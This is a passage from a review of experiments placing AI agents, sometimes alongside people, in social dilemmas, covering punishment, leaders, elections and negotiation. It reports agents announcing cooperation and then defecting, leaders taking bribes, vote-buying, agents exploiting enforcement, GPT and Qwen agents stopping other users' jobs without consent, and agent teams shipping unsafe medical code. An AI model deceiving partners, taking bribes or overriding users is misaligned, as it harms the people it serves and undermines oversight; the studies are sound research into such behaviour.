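To study the effect of skill, researchers need to put different models in the same game. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, heard the others' announcements and then made its choice, which didn't have to match its announcement.

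The largest gap appeared in a game in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner $10 worth of enjoyment and adds $8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives $5 and adds $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner always gains by switching to the expensive dish, whatever the others order, because the other four pay most of the extra cost.

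A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. These averages would result if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. When Llama alone ordered the cheap dish, it lost $1.80 and each Claude agent made $3.20.

Shi and colleagues trace the gap to the announcements. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, as if they had made a promise. The Claude agents ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. The gap appeared in the first round and never closed, even though the agents saw everyone's choices after each round and rated how far they trusted one another. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, because it had more false promises to act on.

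Claude and GPT agents earned the same. Whichever model was in the minority, practically every agent ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. At first most of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they announced their real choices. The honest announcements made their choices predictable but didn't lead them to cooperate. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while they went on earning a third less than they would have by cooperating.

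Llama did badly among the Claude agents because they did not share its understanding of what an announcement meant, not simply because it was a weaker model. Five Llama agents playing together earned 2.99 each, nearly the cooperative maximum, while groups made up only of Claude or only of GPT earned 2.00. Two Llama agents placed among three GPT agents also earned more than the GPT agents did. A newcomer could cause the same problem in a community that relies on promises, even if it is no better than its neighbours at planning.

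The study also included a fishing game, which is closer to a common-pool resource than a restaurant bill is. Each agent could catch up to five fish, and everyone got nothing if the total went above 15. The gaps between agents were smaller than in the restaurant game. A lone Llama agent among Claude agents averaged 1.43 fish, while the Claude agents averaged 2.10. In the reverse case, a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 3.58 while they caught 2.08 each, about the same as Llama agents caught among themselves. The Claude agent took fish that the cautious Llama agents would have left in the lake, so its advantage did them no measurable harm. But overfishing lost the group only one round's catch and did no lasting damage, so the game can't show whether a lake that could be depleted would survive such a member.

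### Stronger and weaker models over a shared resource

Very few studies published by late 2026 deliberately have stronger and weaker models share a resource, and some avoid it on purpose. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim, used only one model per team so that differences in ability would not themselves create leaders, followers or exploitation.

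*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) examines differences in ability between agents using the Minority Game, in which each agent picks one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win, as with drivers choosing between two roads. A stronger model might identify which side the weaker ones tend to prefer and choose the other, but this works only while few agents do it.

In their model, each weaker agent picks the popular side with probability 1/2 + *ε*, and each stronger agent picks the other side with probability *q*. If the stronger agents ignore one another, they lose their advantage once their share of a large population passes

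*f*\* = 2*ε*/(2*ε* + 2*q* − 1).

With *ε* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, this is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Above 25%, the stronger agents crowd onto the same side and lose to the weaker ones.

A small pilot with eleven agents roughly followed this pattern. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent among ten weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents had a slight, unreliable advantage. Two or three Pro agents had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. But the same reversal appeared in a control where the stronger agents shared a rule that ignored the other agents' behaviour, so the pilot is better evidence that copies of a model act alike than that the stronger model outplays the others. This effect might give a community some protection if many members used the same strong agent for the same purpose. The pilot can't show what would happen to a shared resource that can be depleted, such as a pasture, because the game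 doesn't include one.

Two other studies suggest that the effects of ability depend on the setting. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that more sophisticated agents can help or harm the group, depending on the capacity available per member. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed commercially available models in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared disaster. At moderate and high risk, payoffs favoured a different model once the population was larger than a single group. A test with one small group may therefore be a poor guide to which agents would prosper in a large community.

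Guo and colleagues ran the simulation closest to a real commons, and also put five different models into one team, ranging from Claude Opus 5.5 to the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. In a companion game, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river. One cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, although it earned less as a result. In the orchard game, one cooperative agent could not prevent collapse. An agent can work harder when others do too little, but taking fewer apples doesn't make up for others taking too many, because they can pick whatever it leaves. Even a very capable and well-meaning agent would face this limit unless it could also influence what the others took. Guo and colleagues used only three versions of each game, so the result needs repeating.

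An agent needs much less of an advantage to destroy a commons. *Social Priors* (2026) replaced one member of a five-agent fishing group with an agent trained to be antisocial, which had the same right to fish as the others. The other four came from groups that could sustain the fishery on their own, but no group with the antisocial agent lasted the full 12 months.

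## Simulations of monitoring and punishment among AI agents

The peasants in SovSim had no way to punish a greedy king. In other simulations, AI agents can fine free riders, appoint a monitor or vote out a manager. Researchers have tested whether the agents use these powers and whether doing so helps.

### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 human experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members split it equally. The round then ends for one group, while each member of the other can spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token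 spent on punishment takes three from the target.

If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20. If each of the other six then spends one token to punish it, it loses 18. The group could therefore deter free riding with six tokens in total, but each member has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

The human players and some of the models overcame this problem. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer in a round.

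| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
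| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the conventional models, and groups of o1-mini eventually contributed nothing. o1-mini's written reasons often included the argument that free riding would earn it the most. But the result is less general than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of them played only one game. At low and medium effort, o3-mini was also rigid rather than greedy, mostly contributing about half its tokens whatever happened.

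The models that cooperated best rarely punished. Llama 3.3 gave roughly 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more than they rewarded. But no agent in the Llama groups was free-riding, so we can't infer from their success how they would respond to a free-rider.

Agents also seem to avoid peer punishment when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They proposed many penalties, but always assigned them to a central enforcer, either the simulation software or an "Overseer".

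### Punishing the wrong agents

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested peer punishment on Qwen 2.5, an older family of small models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment again took three from the target. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Among the agents, the option lowered contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

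One possible reason is that the agents punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more drew more punishment. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people usually do. Some people also punish generous contributors, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge does not explain the agents' behaviour, because an agent that had just been punished was hardly any more likely to punish in the next round.

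The models answered in free text, and a program converted each answer to a number. When the program couldn't parse an answer, it recorded no punishment, so the agents may have tried to punish more than the results show. These failures may also have weakened deterrence in the game, since a fine the program couldn't parse was presumably never imposed.

Teo also gave the same sanction four different names. No name consistently raised contributions, and Teo concludes that the wording does not explain why punishment failed. But the wording made a large difference at some model sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the sanction a "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". That gap is twice the effect of punishment that Teo reports at this size. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with a "fee" than with no sanction,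 so for that model the wording could change whether the sanction raised or lowered contributions.

Stronger agents could deliberately misuse punishment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to get ahead of their competitors, without being trained or told to. Systems that the researchers designed to resist this exploitation did so in three simulated environments, at no greater cost.

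### How newer models behave

Newer models can be as selfish as the reasoning models of 2024, whether or not they reason before answering. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which each player does better by being selfish. With a single round and no way to enforce cooperation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always made the selfish choice. Gemini did so with its reasoning on or off. Only the much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

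The instructions probably account for part of this. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested the effect of such an instruction when agents can pay to avert a shared disaster. Four of the five models paid even when the chance of disaster was zero. Most of them cut these payments when the researchers told each agent that it cared only about its own cash. Removing the moral language from the prompt did not have this effect.

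So a model has no fixed level of selfishness. In a real community, the operator would set the goal. An operator who tells an agent to get the best possible deal is giving it much the same instruction as CoopEval did.

### Leaders who take bribes

Many groups leave punishment to one member. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied this arrangement in 4,320 games, using GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In each game, five copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each copy received ten points per round and could put them into a shared fund. One copy was the leader throughout and could fine the others. In some games, the others could also offer the leader points with a private note attached. The leader could take the points and still fine the sender.

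Luna leaders fined free riders less if they had paid the leader. When leaders' instructions mentioned only their own earnings, they fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they had offered nothing and 1.8 if they had offered something. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first fined much less overall, but their average fines also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.7, when free riders paid. In the compliance condition, such a bribe reduces *L*, the later loss from getting caught. Milgrom and colleagues found this kind of bribe the hardest to rule out in their model of merchant judges.

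Members of the Haiku groups rarely offered bribes, but their leaders fined so heavily that the fines used up much of what the group gained by cooperating. A group earns 50 points per round if nobody contributes and nobody is fined, while full cooperation would earn 125 on average across the study's settings. With fines but no bribes, Luna groups earned 85 to 97 points and Haiku groups 66 to 83. The Haiku groups earned least when their leaders were told to put the group first.

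Baltaji and Varshney then let everyone see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's response and all the fines. They also ran games in which a scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. In those games, disclosure lowered the earnings of Luna groups by 12% to 15%, except under leaders told to put the group first, where earnings did not clearly change. It lowered the earnings of Haiku groups by 4% to 9%, leaving them with 56 to 58 points, barely more than if nobody had contributed.

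Disclosure helped in one case. Haiku groups with group-first leaders and no scripted member earned 9% more when everything was public. In Luna groups without a scripted member, however, members offered their leaders three to four times as much once they could see that bribes worked.

This is roughly what Ostrom's account of quasi-voluntary compliance would predict, since members learned that one of them was breaking the rules without being punished. Farmers on the Spanish canals could dismiss a guard if they discovered the same thing, but these leaders kept their position until the end of the game. The study therefore shows what can happen when a monitor's conduct is public but the monitor is not accountable to the users. The researchers disclosed everything at once, so we can't tell whether seeing a free rider or seeing a corrupt leader did more damage.

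### Managers whom the group can vote out

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) did let agents replace their enforcer. Groups of five played a similar game for 20 rounds, with six models from different companies. One agent was the manager, who saw what everyone contributed and could punish or reward. Some managers kept the job for the whole game, some faced an election every five rounds, and in other groups the job rotated each round. The study counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything.

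For Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, most of the increase in cooperation that the paper credits to managers seems to have come from letting the agents talk. Copies of Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one, but only the groups with managers could talk. In a separate test without managers, letting the agents talk raised Grok's cooperation rate from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus reached 62% by talking alone and between 56% and 76% when it also had a manager.

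The mixed groups are better evidence that managers help, because their agents could talk with or without one. With an elected manager, all six mixtures of models cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, every mixture that included Qwen cooperated less, by 9 to 19.5 percentage points. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. A single Qwen agent among four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept cooperating without a manager, so peer pressure was enough to restrain one free rider but not two.

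Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups of identical agents kept their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. The manager could vote for itself and the candidate with the most votes won, so two votes out of five were enough if the other three agents each chose someone different. This weakens a system that relies on dismissal, because the right to dismiss a monitor is of little use unless members can agree on a replacement. But the results don't show that the groups kept bad managers, since the mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly, and there is little reason to expect one copy to manage better than another.

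Paying the manager five tokens per round had a clearer effect. Only Claude and Qwen privately offered favours for votes when the manager was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did so once there was a salary. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals whose outcome Seyedin and colleagues could trace. The manager received the salary for holding the post, whereas the guards on the Spanish canals earned their share of the fines by doing the job.

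Openness helped slightly here, unlike in the bribery games. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises about contributions when punishment was public, but broke 2% to 4.3% of them when the target could not tell who had imposed the punishment. Qwen broke about 21% either way. These differences are small, and Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times without estimating the margin of error.

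### When monitoring is nobody's job

A group can also fail because none of its members looks for problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

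Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. Stronger models had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second one. When teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

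The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to attempt a repair if they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Across all the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Controlling for testing, noticing and attempted repairs reduced the difference to 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

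Several obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- Programmers reviewed each other's code, sometimes with orders to look for safety problems.
- The team had a group chat, which helped some of the stronger models on the sepsis task but not consistently.
- Every programmer's instructions made it personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down what a safe system had to do and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and nearly did so on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

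Shared responsibility, which resembles Ostrom's picture of neighbours who watch one another, did worse here than a named monitor. The human experiment with one stronger victim of theft suggested the same. A community that includes AI agents might therefore benefit from appointing a particular member as monitor, whom the others can dismiss. An important gap in this evidence is that all the agents on these teams were working towards the same goal, so the safety lead never had to deal with a cheating member or an attempted bribe.

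### Agents that serve different people

In a real community, most agents would work for different users who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. One of its four environments is a common-pool resource. Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs, so their agents have to decide which jobs matter most. The agents can send messages and stop each other's jobs.

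Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents finished jobs worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12%, 32% and 2%. Larger teams did worse, partly because many of their agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

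GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore make the group look more successful while overriding the people in it, and a researcher who measured only total value would miss this.

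Claude teams did better at every size when they had a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This was true both when only the leader could start or stop jobs and when it could only give advice. When leaders were instructed to rank jobs by value, even teams whose leader could only advise beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. These teams seem to have needed a shared plan more than enforcement, which is encouraging for self-governance. But advice would probably achieve less with an agent whose operator had told it to ignore the plan.

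Measures that worked in one environment often failed in another. In a simulated clinic, stricter instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In another environment, where personal assistants placed shared food orders and booked trips, an agent often completed the purchase before reading the other agents' messages. Rerunning the failed cases fixed 46% of them with Opus 5, and letting only a leader complete the purchase did no better. Software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%.

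### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ways to get selfish agents to cooperate. Two of the four mechanisms they compared, repeated play and reputation, are important in human commons, and the other two rely on binding commitments. They did not include peer punishment.

With a mediator, agents can let a program decide for them, following a plan everyone knows, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect". With a contract, they agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the partner earns nothing. If both players accept a contract that makes a lone defector pay the partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2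 instead of nothing. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

The table shows average earnings across all four games, on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after higher-earning models have gradually replaced lower-earning ones.

| Mechanism | Average earnings | After successful models spread |
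|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation: new partners each round, with records of their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition: same partners each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers proved that each mechanism can in theory support full cooperation among selfish players, although universal defection is also stable. The large differences between the mechanisms' results therefore come from how the models behaved. Reputation, the mechanism closest to the merchant judges' records, did worst, and its results were worse still when agents were also told about their partners' earlier partners. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. A community that needs AI agents to shun known cheats and reward honest partners would be relying on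 something these models did badly.

The two best mechanisms rely on software that carries out every commitment automatically, so an agent cannot refuse to pay what it owes under a contract or take back a decision it has delegated. The agents wrote the contracts and voted on them, which is self-governance of a kind, but the enforcement is more centralized than anything in Törbel. Repetition does not need this software, and it worked almost as well once the less successful models had dropped out.

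Unlike most of these simulations, CoopEval put different models in the same game, so it also shows which models gained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Enforceable contracts made the group much better off overall but did not guarantee each member a fair share.

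## Experiments with people and AI agents in the same group

Experiments that put people and AI agents in the same group are more relevant to whether self-governance can hold than simulations made up entirely of AI agents, which can't show what people would tolerate. These experiments can test whether people notice what an agent does and whether they respond to it as they would to a neighbour.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, counted more than 160 experiments on how people cooperate with machines. Very few of the group experiments include an AI that is much better than the people at anything. In some, the "AI" is a short script or even a person labelled as an AI. In others, the people and the AI never interact. For example, in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips in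 groups of three, and language models then played the same games among themselves.

### When one player is called an AI

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one simple program in each group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The account grew by half and the four players split it equally, so each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it. About half of the participants read that the fourth player was human, and the others read that it was an AI. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average.

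The 236 people in the final sample did not give less alongside an AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Under both labels, contributions started between 40 and 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and a formal test ruled out a difference of 5 or more. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and this response was about equally strong under both labels.

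The players saw only the group's total, which probably explains much of the result. Suppose each of the three people gives 40 tokens and the program gives nothing. The program ends the round with 145 tokens and each person with 105, but nobody can tell which of the others held back. The players also had no way to punish the program. Its strategy had no detectable effect on what people gave. This is slightly at odds with the idea that people follow the group, since a program that gives everything adds 100 tokens to the total. So people kept their cooperative habits with an AI in the group, but they could not identify one that was free-riding.

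Labels matter more when people can single somebody out. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All the players were people, but each saw the other two labelled as human or AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 73 pence a round and the others about 88 pence. Most of the gap came from AI-labelled players getting worse terms rather than being left out of deals, and it appeared even in deals that all three players accepted.

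The players labeled as AI had no advantage that could justify this treatment. People may be ready to join forces against an AI, which a community might need if an agent became too powerful, but here they did so without any such threat. This treatment could also harm a person whom the AI represents. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people treat a machine more generously when they know that a human receives its earnings. But in the bargaining game, describing the AI as someone's delegate hardly changed the gap, although the estimate doesn't rule out a modest effect.

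*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* reports a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people, who cooperated less with partners they assumed to be machines. Peer rewards and peer punishments each raised cooperation, but only the two together closed the gap. This is evidence that combining rewards and punishments can overcome people's bias against machines, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could restrain a machine.

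Unlike scripts, real language models can also talk. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, with messages before each choice. Some played against other people, and the rest played against AI agents they knew were machines. People cooperated as often with agents instructed to be fair as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

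The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, yet participants rated them as more trustworthy than human partners. An agent that people trust despite its broken promises could do very well in a community that relies on reputation. But this experiment paired strangers, changed the pairs every round, and included no shared resource or sanctions.

### Sharing a road with many copies

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a shared resource that people and language models used at the same time. Twenty commuters chose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. A road carrying *n* of the 20 took

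20 + 80 × *n*/20 minutes,

so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Before each round, a broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, and warned that many drivers might now switch to it.

Eight of the 24 rooms had 5 AI agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. All the agents were GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. People knew that some of the other players were AI, but not how many or which ones. The table gives average travel times in minutes.

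| AI agents among the 20 | People | AI agents | Whole room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

In agent-only tests, the models' written reasons were mostly that other drivers would follow the tip and crowd the recommended road, so almost every agent avoided it. With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, the agents take 80 minutes and the people take 40. An agent that switched roads would take only 44 minutes, but the agents hardly ever switched.

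People found the quick road without knowing much about the other players. When asked what share of the players were AI, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average in rooms where the actual share was 25%, 50% and 75%. To find the road, they needed only their tendency to change roads after a slow trip and stay put after a fast one. In the last ten rounds in the rooms with 15 agents, people took the recommended road 95% of the time.

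Recruitment order weakens the comparison between rooms. The researchers filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so early arrivals were more likely to end up with 5 agents and late arrivals with 15. If people who sign up early play differently, that could explain some of the change down the table. Ezaki and colleagues say that the recruitment order limits causal claims. The researchers also approved some replacement sessions after seeing early results. The gap within a room is more reliable, because the people and agents there faced the same roads on the same days, and the formula makes the empty road fast for anyone who takes it.

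Contrary to the usual worry, people did better than the agents in this experiment. The agents were in the majority, and they all made the same mistake. Simulations with stronger and weaker models had already suggested that copies of a model crowd together. Better models might not fix this. Reasoning reduced the crowding in agent-only groups of GPT-5.4-mini, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning.

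The people's advantage also depended on the resource being a road, where a traffic jam is gone by the next morning. If 15 agents overgrazed a shared pasture, there would be less grass left for everyone. Even on the road, rooms with 15 agents were slower overall than all-human rooms, which averaged about 62 minutes. If each agent had been driving for an absent owner, the crowding would have harmed those 15 owners.

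### Whose words the group adopts

People also need to agree on what their words mean before they can enforce a rule. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested how AI agents affect this kind of agreement. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape. In each round, each player met a random partner, wrote one sentence, and earned more if the pair's sentences were similar. The agreement score is the average similarity between all the descriptions in the last round, where 1 means everyone wrote the same thing.

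| People | AI agents | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, while a larger minority hindered agreement. When agents were a large majority, the group agreed again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. The group settled on descriptions of a recognisable thing when it had three agents, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and on lists of geometric parts when it had 18, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". With eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' way of describing the shape than the agents moved towards theirs.

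The agents began with similar descriptions, because they were copies of one model, and changed them less than people did. They did not argue for them. To test how much this stubbornness mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the eight-agent version with new instructions. Agents told to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by about another 10%, and their influence on the underlying ideas, relative to their influence on vocabulary, more than doubled. Agents told to copy their partners lost much of that influence without clearly changing how much the group agreed. Extortioners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma profit from the same kind of stubbornness.

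The researchers also replaced the agents with a smaller, weaker version of the same model. This is one of the few times anyone has varied an AI's ability within a mixed group. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The weaker agents could not keep their descriptions consistent from one round to the next, so people mostly reached agreement among themselves. On this evidence, a more capable minority disrupted the group more, although nobody had given it extra power.

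These results come from very few groups. The study had 127 participants across eight conditions, and the numbers add up to one group of 24 in each. Members of a group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so one odd group could produce a dip or a peak in the table. The statistical tests compare individuals and pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

If the pattern holds, it matters for collective rule-making. Much can depend on how people read a single word, as in Ostrom's example of a rule that each irrigator must send one individual for one day. Agents built on the same model could repeat the same reading of "one day" in every conversation until it became normal, without winning a vote or an argument. People in the group with 18 agents said they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three, even though they had ended up using it. A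 community could likewise mistake a shared habit for consent, and then find that members don't feel bound by the rule.

However, nobody in this game had anything to lose by accepting one description over another. A farmer who would lose half a day's water under the agents' interpretation would have a much stronger reason to resist it.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the clearest test of a real difference in skill. In an internal marketplace, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in once trading began.

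The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference. They carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and ping-pong balls.

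In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku (p = .001). Prices differed too:

| Comparison | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same item, sold by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | $3.64 more for the seller | .011 |
| Selling, across all four runs | $2.68 more for the seller | .030 |
| Buying, across all four runs | $2.45 less for the buyer | .015 |

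These gaps are fairly large for items with a median price of $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer. Opus agents were also more likely to sell a given item, but that difference could have been luck (p = .057). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

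The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce (p = .345).

The survey was small and could miss a mild preference for Opus, and not everyone finished it. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues. The price gaps are more reliable than the survey because Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same items across runs, although the agents still chose which deals to make.

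*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes the survey result to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That is true of an ordinary market, but the survey showed participants their results from all four runs, and they still did not reliably pick out the better agent's work. Perhaps they cared less about a few dollars than about which objects they ended up with.

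Unnoticed losses are a serious problem for the kind of monitoring Ostrom described, because her monitors, like the farmer waiting at the canal gate, act when they have something to lose. People who don't know they have lost anything have no reason to watch, complain or join a boycott. The merchant judges in the model by Milgrom and colleagues also could do nothing until a victim came forward. So the chance of getting caught, *p* in the compliance condition, falls close to zero even if every deal is public.

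The Opus agents bargained better without breaking any rules, so a monitor who checked every message would have found nothing to punish. The loss is visible only when many deals are compared, as Anthropic did. A community could keep a shared record of prices or harvests and look for members who always do better than the others, but it would then have to decide whether being good at bargaining is an offence. Giving every member an equally capable agent would avoid that question, if the community could afford it.

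### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments lets people and a much more capable agent draw on the same exhaustible resource while the people can talk, make rules and punish. The programs in the public goods game had no skill, the road could not be used up, and players in the description game shared no resource. In Project Deal, agents dealt only with other agents, as in the restaurant game, where Claude agents profited from Llama's trust.

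Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a related setup in which an AI divided a common pool of money among people. Groups of four received money from the pool and chose how much to pay back, and whatever they paid back grew by 40%. When the pool was divided equally in every round, only 5% of the groups still had all four members taking part after 40 rounds. The researchers then had an AI trained on simulated players divide the pool. It stopped giving money to people who paid little back, usually for a short time, and then included them again. With the AI, 65% of groups kept the pool going to the end with at least one member taking part, and over half of those still had all four.

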